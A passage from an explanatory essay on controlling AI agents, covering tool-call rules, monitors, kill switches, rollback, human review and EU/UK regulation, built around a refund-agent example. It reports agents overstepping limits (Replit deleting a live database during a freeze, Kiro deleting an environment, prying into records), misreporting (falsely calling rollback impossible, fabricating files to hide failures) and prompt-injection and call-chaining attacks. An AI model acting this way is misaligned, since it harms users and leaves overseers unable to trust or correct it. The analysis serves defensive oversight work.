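    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.value:  block
    otherwise:                               allow
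```

Suppose the model calls the payment tool to refund £83 for the £38 kettle. The software that enforces the rule sits between the model and the payment tool, so it receives the call first. The customer matches the open case and the order belongs to that customer, so the first two checks pass. The software then looks up the order's value, finds that it is £38, and blocks the call before it reaches the payment company. The model receives an error message with the reason and submits a new call for £38, and the refund goes through.

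The rule works only if `open_case` and `order.value` come from the shop's own systems, because the model could get them wrong if it filled them in. The rule also can't verify that the kettle was cracked, so it would allow a £38 refund for an undamaged one.

### Tests of rule-based systems

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, automated much of this. Their rules allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, and any call that matches no rule fails. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current rules allow and $A(P')$ the set under the proposed rules, the change takes effect automatically only when

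$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any proposed change that would allow a new call needs approval. In practice, only 6% of proposed changes needed it.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The share fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent. However, the software approved every expansion automatically in these tests, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the model wrote rules than of the guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

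*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) controls agents with rules, each consisting of a trigger, a condition and a response such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In tests of an agent that controls a household robot, the rules reduced the share of hazardous tasks completed to zero in all ten categories, from as much as 79% in one of them. The share of safe tasks completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%.

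In another test, the researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. They had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks, so a deployer facing unfamiliar risks should expect worse results. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot caught only 71% of the hazards.

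CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, also controls where data can go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. One model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
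4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against the rules.

In the shop, the trusted request would be the standing instruction to handle complaints, and each complaint would be untrusted. A complaint with a hidden instruction to refund everyone could corrupt a value such as an order number, but it couldn't add a tool call.

Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension of CaMeL that checks the model's program before any of it runs. They compared the two systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacker, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and the extension completed 51. Both blocked the same 17 harmless tasks, and another 22 failed under both because the model's program didn't do what the user wanted. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected agent, so we can't tell exactly how many more tasks the model would have completed without the checks.

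Agents complete fewer tasks under these checks partly because they struggle to recover after a block. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested a checker on τ-bench, the customer-service simulation. The checker could intercept forbidden actions in up to 94% of runs, but the agents often failed to find an allowed alternative before they ran out of turns. Newer systems try to help the agent recover. The system in *MENTOR* (2026) tells the agent which allowed calls would bring it closer to finishing. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan, checks it against the rules before any tool runs, and uses it to guide the agent after a block. The paper reports 1.7 times the average task success of the best alternatives, with no violations.

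Blocking a wrong change that the agent couldn't repair later, such as the £83 refund, can even raise task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found this effect with simple checks on tool calls.

Attack tests leave out much of what a deployer needs to know. A system could block every attack in AgentDojo and still let the refund agent open fourteen records, because the agent pried without being attacked. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, the researchers allowed all "non-sensitive" tools that only read data, so whether the surname search was allowed would depend on how somebody had labelled it. *Ajar* (2026) proposes a more suitable measure. The test gives the defence possible next calls at different points in a harmless task, and scores whether the defence allows the calls the task needs and denies the rest.

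### What a checker can enforce

Even a perfectly written rule may be impossible to enforce. Schneider considered a checker that watches a program's steps and can halt it before a forbidden one. Such a checker can't see the future or compare the run with other possible runs. He proved that it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. ("Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of AI research.)

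Write $\Gamma$ for the set of runs that obey a rule, $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps and $\tau$ for any continuation. The rule is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \; \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Every run that breaks a rule of this kind has a step after which nothing can put it right. "Never refund more than the order value" is such a rule, because refunding £83 on an order worth less breaks it whatever the agent does next. The checker can halt the run just before that step.

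The rule "eventually email the customer" doesn't qualify. An agent that hasn't sent the email might still send it at the next step, so the checker can never establish that the rule has been broken. Halting the agent wouldn't help either, since it would then never send the email. In Schneider's commercial example, a checker can stop a seller from doing anything other than deliver after a customer pays, but it can't make the seller deliver.

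A checker can't enforce a deadline such as "email the customer within ten minutes" by halting the agent. The deadline has a definite moment of failure, but time keeps passing after the agent stops. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's result by separating the events that a checker can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

A checker that sees one run at a time can't determine whether an agent follows a fairness rule, such as not favouring customers who spend a lot, because that depends on how the agent treats other customers.

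Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold back a program's actions or insert its own than if it can only halt the program. The shop's monitor, for example, could hold the refund until the agent has also requested the confirmation email, then release both. This works only if the agent can write the email before it sees the result of the refund. If it needs that result first, it never requests the email, so the refund is never released.

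Another option is to check the agent's plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension can reject an agent's program unless every path through it leads to a required call. In a simulated security team, it rejected all seven unsafe plans, including one that never isolated an infected computer and one that opened a ticket but never resolved it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of the seven, as the researchers expected, because they had designed the plans to fall outside what its rules cover. A program that passes the check can still fail when it runs, for example if the mail server is down when it tries to send an email.

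MENTOR turns the duty into a prohibition by barring the agent from declaring itself finished until it has met its obligations. "Eventually email the customer" becomes "never close the case before emailing the customer", which a checker can enforce. The agent could still stall, but the shop can spot a stalled case more easily than one the agent has closed without telling anyone.

### Three rules for the refund agent

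A spending cap is the easiest kind of rule to enforce, though it needs a memory. The refund rule above has a hole, because the agent could refund the same £38 kettle twice and each call would pass. The fix is to subtract earlier refunds from the order value. A daily cap works the same way:

```
before refund(order, customer, amount):
    if refunded_today + amount > daily_cap:  block
```

The check against the cap and the update to the total have to happen as one operation. Suppose the cap is £5,000, the total so far is £4,950, and two runs each request £38 at the same moment. If both read the total before either updates it, each calculates a new total of £4,988 and passes the check, and the shop pays out £5,026 in all.

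The next rule concerns a sequence of actions. The agent may read customers' addresses and send emails, but it must not read one customer's address and then email it to another customer. Schneider's example of a sequence rule, "no Send after FileRead", needs only two states, one for before the program reads a file and one for after. Applied literally to the refund agent, it would block every confirmation email, because the agent always reads a record first. To enforce its own rule, the shop must keep track of whose record the agent read. *Sapien* (2026) presents a language for writing such rules. A rule can store a value from one call, such as a customer's reference, and compare it with a value in a later call. The agent may make a call only if the sequence so far could still become a permitted one.

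Attackers already exploit rules that check one call at a time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites an attack benchmark, STAC, in which more than 90% of attacks succeeded by spreading the violation over a chain of calls that each looked harmless. It is hard for the shop to list every way the agent could leak the address. The agent might put it in a payment reference or a note on someone else's order, and a rule about emails would miss both.

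"Do not mislead the customer" is harder still to enforce, because the call that sends an email contains only its text, which may not show whether the email is misleading. "Your refund will arrive within three days" may be true for one bank and false for another, and an email can also mislead by leaving something out. Schneider's reason does not apply here, since the rule has the form "never do X" and a checker could enforce it if it could recognise X. Code can check parts of the rule, such as whether the sum in the email matches the refund.

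For the rest, the shop would need a language model as judge, which Sapien uses for conditions written in plain language. The shop would then lose the certainty that made rules attractive. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic's classifier for approving its coding agent's actions missed 17% of 52 overeager actions in a test set. The shop might do better to stop the agent from writing free text and let it choose from a dozen messages written by a person. Customers with unusual problems would then get stiff replies or be referred to a clerk.

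### Stopping a run

When no rule prevents a harmful behaviour, the usual fallback is a kill switch, which stops the agent. An automatic kill switch works only if someone specifies its trigger in advance. If the trigger is a list of forbidden behaviours, the switch adds little, because whoever wrote the list could have blocked the same behaviours at the tool call.

A trigger can still respond to symptoms whose cause nobody foresaw. The shop might pause refunds when the hourly total reaches twice its usual level. That would catch a surge caused by a badly edited policy, a hijacked agent or a fault in the payment tool. It would miss an agent that emails one stranger a day, because the totals would look normal.

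A person can also press the button for a reason that no written rule covers, but has to notice the problem first. At 10,000 complaints a day, the agent closes about seven a minute. If a clerk takes ten minutes to spot a fault, the fault could already have affected about 70 customers.

Casper and Mindermann treat stopping as part of the wider principle of interruptibility, under which people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. The controls therefore have to sit outside the model's reasoning loop. An instruction in the prompt to stop when asked doesn't meet this requirement. Developers build the controls, and deployers set the thresholds for their own business.

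The principle also calls for responses between letting the agent continue and shutting it down. Casper and Mindermann cite IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by slowing the agent's tool calls, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent shutdown. The shop could withdraw the refund tool but let the agent keep answering questions. These intermediate responses matter because a sudden stop can itself do damage. If the agent halts between steps 6 and 7 of the kettle run, the refund will have gone out without the customer knowing.

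Their principle of runtime assurance helps with choosing the trigger. It requires a deployed agent to keep the properties that testers checked before release, even as its memory and surroundings change. Something other than the agent has to check this, because an agent that has drifted may also misreport its own behaviour. If the refund agent opened one record per complaint in testing and now opens three, the shop can slow the agent down without knowing why it changed. The comparison depends on good tests, and it can't reveal a fault that the agent had from the start.

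### Undoing what an agent did

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes rollbacks, tools that void or undo an agent's actions. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Rollbacks could protect a user whose agent malfunctions, and limit the harm when a hijacked agent spreads malicious text to other agents. They could also make people more willing to deal with agents. For example, two users might let their agents trade on condition that the payment is reversed if an independent party finds that one agent tricked the other.

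The common objection to rollback is that it needs a safe state to return to. The shop can save copies of its own database, which mostly takes money and discipline, but it also has to know which copy is safe. If a false entry has been in the agent's memory for three weeks, last night's copy contains it too, and going back three weeks would erase the records of about 210,000 complaints. Casper and Mindermann recommend saving checkpoints of an agent's memory and validating new information before the agent stores it.

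Outside the database, there may be no earlier state to restore. *Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into those that are reversible, those that a further action can offset, and those that are irreversible. The table applies these categories to the refund agent.

| Action | Type | What the shop can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an order's status | Reversible | Restore the old status | Nothing, if nobody relied on it |
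| Refunds £83 instead of £38 | Can be offset | Ask for £45 back | A loss, if the customer refuses |
| Emails a stranger | Can be partly offset | Send a correction | The stranger has read the email |
| Opens fourteen records | Irreversible | Delete the agent's copy | The data has already been exposed |

The saga pattern, an old idea in database engineering, pairs each action with one that offsets it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that deployers sort actions in advance and require explicit authorisation for any that can't be offset. It warns that this gets harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's change may disturb another's work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each tool call and runs the paired action after a failure. If the software finds no paired action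 for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects, which would be wrong for a tool that sends emails.

A careless rollback can also cause an agent to repeat an action. Suppose the shop restores its database to the moment before the kettle refund. The payment company has already paid the £38, but the database no longer shows the refund, so the agent issues it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated this kind of double payment in agent software. To prevent it, the shop can keep a separate record of actions already completed outside its systems, such as payments. The rollback leaves this record unchanged, and the agent's software checks it before paying.

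Few researchers have built rollback for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 offer some form of it. The 27 include systems that only correct a stored fact, which is much easier than recovering a payment.

Chan, Wei and colleagues also see reasons why businesses might resist rollbacks. A merchant can't plan stock if customers' agents keep reversing orders. And if actions are easy to undo, developers and users have less reason to prevent mistakes, while whoever runs the rollback service pays for those mistakes. The researchers suggest insurance with premiums and deductibles, so that careless users bear some of the cost.

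### The Replit and Kiro deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor building an app with Replit's coding agent, reported on social media that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but when he tried one it worked.

The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, so nothing enforced it. Applying least privilege, with a credential that let the agent change a test copy but not the live database, would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said soon afterwards that the company was introducing automatic separation of test and live databases. A rule checked at the tool call would also have worked, and AgentSpec has a ready-made condition for destructive commands. A kill switch would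 probably have been too slow. Lemkin recovered his data from the backup only because he didn't rely on what the agent told him, which is a good argument for keeping the restore function outside the agent's control.

The Kiro case is more disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service the previous December. Engineers had let it make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said somebody had misconfigured the access controls, which gave the engineer involved broader permissions than expected. It also said the interruption affected one region of one service, which customers use to track their costs.

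In both accounts, the same control was missing. An agent with an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can, so a narrower role, without the right to delete a live environment, would have prevented the outage. Setting that limit required knowing only that deleting a live environment would be serious, not predicting that an agent would try to fix one by deleting it. Rollback would have been a poor substitute, because the environment was out of action for 13 hours even though engineers could rebuild it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

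## Human approval and supervision

A second reviewer, like the one Amazon now requires for access to live systems, helps only if that person notices when something is wrong. Supervision is effective when the person can see what matters, understands it, has the time and authority to act, and does act. A harmful action goes ahead if any of these conditions fails, so the chance of stopping one is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{sees}) \times P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{can act}) \times P(\text{acts})$$

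where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. If each is 90%, the supervisor stops about 66% of harmful actions.

In the prying run, where the refund agent opened fourteen customers' records to pay one refund, supervision could fail at the first condition. Suppose a clerk has to approve every tool call and sees a request to search customers by surname. The clerk can't see that the search will return fourteen records, because it hasn't run yet, so even a careful clerk might approve it.

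### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. These methods differ mainly in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. An agent that needs approval waits, while one that is only being watched carries on. If the review comes afterwards, the agent has already finished.

Requiring approval is safest when the clerk is away, because the search can't run until someone approves it. It offers much less protection if the clerk clicks "approve" without reading. Watching the agent work takes fewer decisions, but the surname search is over in a second, so the person watching has to step in quickly. A review afterwards is too late to protect the thirteen strangers whose records the search returned, but the reviewer can see how many records came back and spend as long on the case as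 it needs.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and some of its premises are much better supported than others.

One argument for having people supervise agents during a run is that developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, and people who read only the finished output miss errors. These are good reasons for live checks, but a person doesn't have to do all of them. For example, an automatic rule can block an £83 refund for a £38 kettle without a clerk reviewing it.

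The argument's next premise is that current designs overload users. Users have to do their own work while judging the agent's steps, following its plan and foreseeing the consequences, and the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. After many requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, where seeing a recommendation first makes them more likely to agree with it. This premise is the best-supported part of the argument because researchers had already documented both biases in users of earlier automated systems.

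The third premise is that operators' skills fade with long use of automation. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as the system does more, so they are less prepared when it fails. The evidence for AI agents is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is different from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a supervisor would miss.

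People then fall back on shortcuts. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues that the paper cites, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. These shortcuts save time and are often right, but they fail when an agent's account of its work is wrong. Another study in the review found agents that hid failures by fabricating files or substituting different sources.

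The last premise is that users' approvals could feed back into training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward confident, oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder. An agent might also learn which mistakes people tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible and do not claim to have observed it.

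The argument combines approval fatigue and loss of skill, which need different remedies. A tired clerk may recover overnight, but one who has forgotten how to judge a refund needs practice without the agent. Fatigue alone is enough to make requiring approval for every action unreliable, even if the loss of skill turns out to be small.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They partly accept the objection that better tools would solve the problem, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. They also do not expect better-aligned models to make supervision unnecessary, because if developers align those models by training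 on users' preferences, the result depends on the judgement of the same tired users.

### What people miss when they check an agent's work

Supervisors also miss errors for reasons other than fatigue. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect (a fault with no visible symptom). Some misread the evidence they did produce. Participants' ability to find defects varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same.

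This could happen at the shop if a developer asks a coding agent to write the refund rule and the agent writes one that doesn't subtract earlier refunds from the order value. The developer tests a £38 refund for the kettle and an £83 refund, and the rule correctly allows the first and blocks the second. Only a second £38 refund for the same kettle would reveal the fault, and a developer who doesn't think to try it will feel as confident as one whose code is correct.

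*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes perceived oversight (how well people think they are checking), behavioural oversight (what they do to check) and effective oversight (whether the checking works). A shop that records how long each clerk spends on a request measures only behavioural oversight. To measure effective oversight, it needs cases where it already knows what is wrong.

Any miss rate from such an experiment would poorly predict the rate in another workplace. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise software agents, most work on the subject is conceptual or consists of controlled studies that mostly use artificial checking tasks. The variation between tasks in the 36-person study is another reason for caution.

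Noticing that something is wrong may not be enough to correct it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on whether people can locate and define the errors of agents that operate a computer. A clerk supervising a refund agent who senses a problem but can't find the faulty step can only stop the whole run, which leaves the customer without a refund.

### How people supervise Claude Code

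The best evidence from real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with its models from late 2025 and early 2026. Much of this evidence concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each of its actions, but they can switch to full automatic approval.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

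Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Such questions help only when the model registers some uncertainty. In the prying run, the surname search was just the next step, so nothing prompted the agent to ask about it.

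Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

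### Fewer approvals, better-placed interventions?

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as a change in users' strategy. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company's staff showed a similar trend between August and December 2025, when their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session and Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

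The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data, noting that experienced users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. After an increase of four percentage points, about 91% of turns are still uninterrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the increase could also come from the approval settings, because a new user who dislikes an action can reject it when Claude asks for approval, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt to stop it.

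Many interruptions are ordinary collaboration and provide little evidence of whether people catch harmful actions. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Anthropic's figures show that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience, but they don't show how many errors people miss. The success rate among Anthropic's staff doesn't show this either, because successful runs can include harmful steps. To find out whether supervision improves with experience, researchers would need to count rejected requests and interruptions together, as well as the errors that got past both.

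The shift is easier to defend for programming than for refunds. A developer can usually test a change and reverse it before release, so stepping in late may do little harm. The shop's agent closes about seven complaints a minute, and nobody can take back an email sent to a stranger. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action and should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the shop's numbers also support it.

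### Eleven reviewers

In a busy hour, the shop's agent handles 500 complaints and makes four tool calls for each, or 2,000 actions. If a clerk takes 20 seconds to review one, checking them all takes

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 20}{3{,}600} \approx 11.1 \text{ hours}$$

so the shop needs about eleven full-time reviewers on duty, and none of them can pause. Across a normal day of 10,000 complaints, the work would fill about 28 eight-hour shifts without breaks.

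Now suppose the shop reviews only refunds above £100, and that these make up a tenth of all refunds.

| What the clerks review | Actions an hour | Time needed | What goes unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 | 11.1 hours | Nothing |
| Every refund | 500 | 2.8 hours | All look-ups and emails |
| Refunds above £100 | 50 | 17 minutes | Those, plus 450 smaller refunds |

The threshold saves 97.5% of the reviewing time. If large refunds average £200 and small ones £35, the refunds above the threshold account for nearly 40% of the money paid out. But if the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong regardless of size, nine of the ten wrong refunds each hour fall below the threshold. One of them could be an £83 refund for a £38 kettle. The agent could also split a £120 refund into two of £60, and neither would be reviewed unless the rule adds up all payments on an order.

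The look-ups are a bigger gap in supervision, because a clerk who sees only large payments would catch none of them. If the agent pries in 2% of runs, it opens the records of 130 strangers an hour.

A single reviewer could do better by spending 17 minutes of each hour on large refunds and the other 43 reading the full traces of about 21 randomly chosen finished runs, at two minutes each. Over an eight-hour shift, the reviewer would have about a 97% chance of seeing a run in which the agent opened a stranger's record. The agent would have opened about 1,000 such records by then, but the shop would probably learn of the problem that day and could switch to the rebuilt record tool.

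All these figures assume that 20 seconds is enough. A clerk can compare a sum with an order value in that time, but software does that better. A clerk is more useful for deciding whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle or a dirty one, which may well take longer. If one clerk spent the whole hour on the 50 large refunds, each refund would get 72 seconds.

### What the remedies need from measurement

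The threshold is one way of asking for approval only when an action is consequential, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. The shop first has to work out which actions are consequential, and general statistics won't help much. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions would mean 16 an hour at the shop. But Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and emails make up a quarter of the refund agent's actions. Nobody can undo a look-up of a customer's record either, so half of the agent's actions would count as irreversible. The shop would have to rank actions by likely harm, using its own data on how often each kind goes wrong and what happens when it does.

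Summaries could reduce how much an approver has to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. For the kettle, the clerk would see one case instead of four requests, and could notice that the sum in the email differs from the refund. The shop's software would have to hold the refund and the email until the clerk approved them. The software should also build the summary from the trace, because an agent writing its own could leave out the fourteen records. If the agent does write the summary, someone has to check a sample of its summaries against the raw logs, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

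An AI reviewer can read every action without getting tired, but the shop needs to know how often it misses harmful actions and flags harmless ones. If most of its alarms are false, the clerks who check them will get used to dismissing them, which is another form of approval fatigue. Anchoring is also a risk, since a clerk who sees the AI's verdict first is more likely to agree with it. The shop could ask clerks to record their own decision before it shows them the verdict. That takes more time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

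With planned checkpoints, the agent pauses at set points whether or not it is uncertain. A checkpoint is most useful just before a step that nobody can undo. For the refund agent, one could come after a search has counted the matching customers but before the agent opens their records. The clerk would then see that the search had matched fourteen customers and could refuse. Traces of past failures can show where else to put checkpoints, although the methods for finding the decisive step in a trace still make many errors. Too many checkpoints would bring back approval of every action.

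All these remedies depend on an alert supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing alertness directly with planted errors, which they call canaries. The shop might add a false refund request to each reviewer's queue every hour and make sure that it can never be paid. If reviewers missed 8 of 40, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 35%. The true rate for real errors could be higher, because planted ones are often easier to spot. The shop would still learn more from this test than from any record of how many requests its clerks had approved. A reviewer who missed several in a row could be given a break or a different task.

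Review times provide a warning with less effort. If clerks spend less and less time on each request while their approval rate stays the same, or no longer slow down for complicated cases, they may have stopped reading. The same pattern could mean that they have become more skilled, so the shop needs planted errors to tell the two apart. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures amount to workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour in response. For example, a clerk who knows about the timer can leave a request open for 20 seconds without reading it.

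### Oversight in financial firms

British financial firms already rely heavily on people to check their agents. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed the sector in 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) explains that in most cases the agent recommends and a person decides. Fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The shop's agent, which pays refunds unattended, would be unusual at these firms.

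The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawing on the regulator's supervisory work, contacts with industry and AI testing programmes. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA warns that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk. Firms can rely on review too heavily and take false comfort from it while faults in the model or its governance remain, and the review can become a box-ticking exercise.

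National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, so staff had no clear route for escalating issues or challenging decisions when risks emerged. However alert they were, staff at these firms had too little authority to act. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the features of safer firms. The FCA's 20 case studies are illustrative, so they can't show how common either kind of firm is, and they create no new requirements.

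Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, also have doubts about relying on human review and consider overall accountability more important. An accountable manager has a reason to find out whether the clerks' reviews work, but still needs a way to measure how well they work.

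The FCA's most practical advice, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes it, is that a firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it if people keep having to step in, so that the problem doesn't arise. The shop should therefore record every refund its clerks reject and why. If they keep rejecting refunds that exceed the order value, the shop should write a rule to block such refunds and give the clerks something else to check.

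## How missing tools make regulation harder

The FCA's advice, to change a model that people keep having to correct, works for a firm that counts the corrections. A regulator outside the firm usually has no such count. The claim that missing tools make agents hard to regulate rests on four premises:

1. A rule about conduct works only if somebody can recognise a breach.
2. An agent's breaches often lie in a sequence of actions, and current tools record or classify sequences poorly.
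3. A duty to control an agent presupposes controls that the responsible party can apply.
4. No coarser rule does the same work.

If all four hold, rules about what agents do will go largely unenforced until better tools exist.

### How often a breach must come to light

Taken literally, the premise about recognising breaches asks too much. Speed limits have some effect even though the police miss most speeding. What matters is whether breaking the rule pays. If a breach saves a company $b$, the regulator detects it with probability $p$ and the fine is $F$, compliance is cheaper when

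$$pF > b$$

Fines can deter breaches even when regulators miss most of them, but not when the chance of detection is close to zero. Suppose a shop saves €20,000 by leaving its agent's record tool unrestricted. With a 5% chance of detection, a fine above €400,000 would deter it. With a 0.1% chance, the fine would have to exceed €20 million. A small shop could never pay that much, so the fine would deter it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

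For agents, $p$ depends heavily on the company's own records. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that rigorous monitoring produces evidence against the company, while minimal monitoring lets it plausibly claim ignorance. One finding can also be evidence of several breaches. If a bank discovers bias through monitoring that a financial regulator ordered, it may have found breaches of the AI Act and data protection law as well. Regulators can weaken the incentive to monitor less by requiring records and by being more lenient with companies that report their own failures. The UK's data protection regulator already takes self-reporting into account.

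### Which agents the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act is a good test of the premises about sequences and controls because it assigns specific duties to specific parties. It entered into force in August 2024, and its most demanding rules for AI systems cover those it classes as high-risk. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, 2026).

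The requirements will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). The amendment did not change the Act's general application date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Because the high-risk duties do not yet apply, they have no enforcement record, and the tools can be compared only with the text of the duties. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a key reason for the delay was the late arrival of technical standards, which are meant to make the Act's general requirements specific.

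The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunds are not among the areas of use the Act lists. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A product sold only for refunds should easily meet that condition. Better traces of the prying run, in which the agent opened fourteen customers' records, would therefore not bring the agent under the high-risk duties, though data protection law would still apply.

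Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list, however. Suppose the shop also sells in Ireland and buys a second agent from the same software company to decide whether customers may pay for a €600 cooker in instalments. The agent reads the applicant's record, requests a credit report and accepts or refuses the application. In one run, it also opens the purchase histories of three of the applicant's neighbours before refusing. It has permission to read customer records and to refuse applications, so no single call exceeds its permissions. The breach is that it read the neighbours' records before deciding on the applicant's request.

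Five articles bear directly on such an agent.

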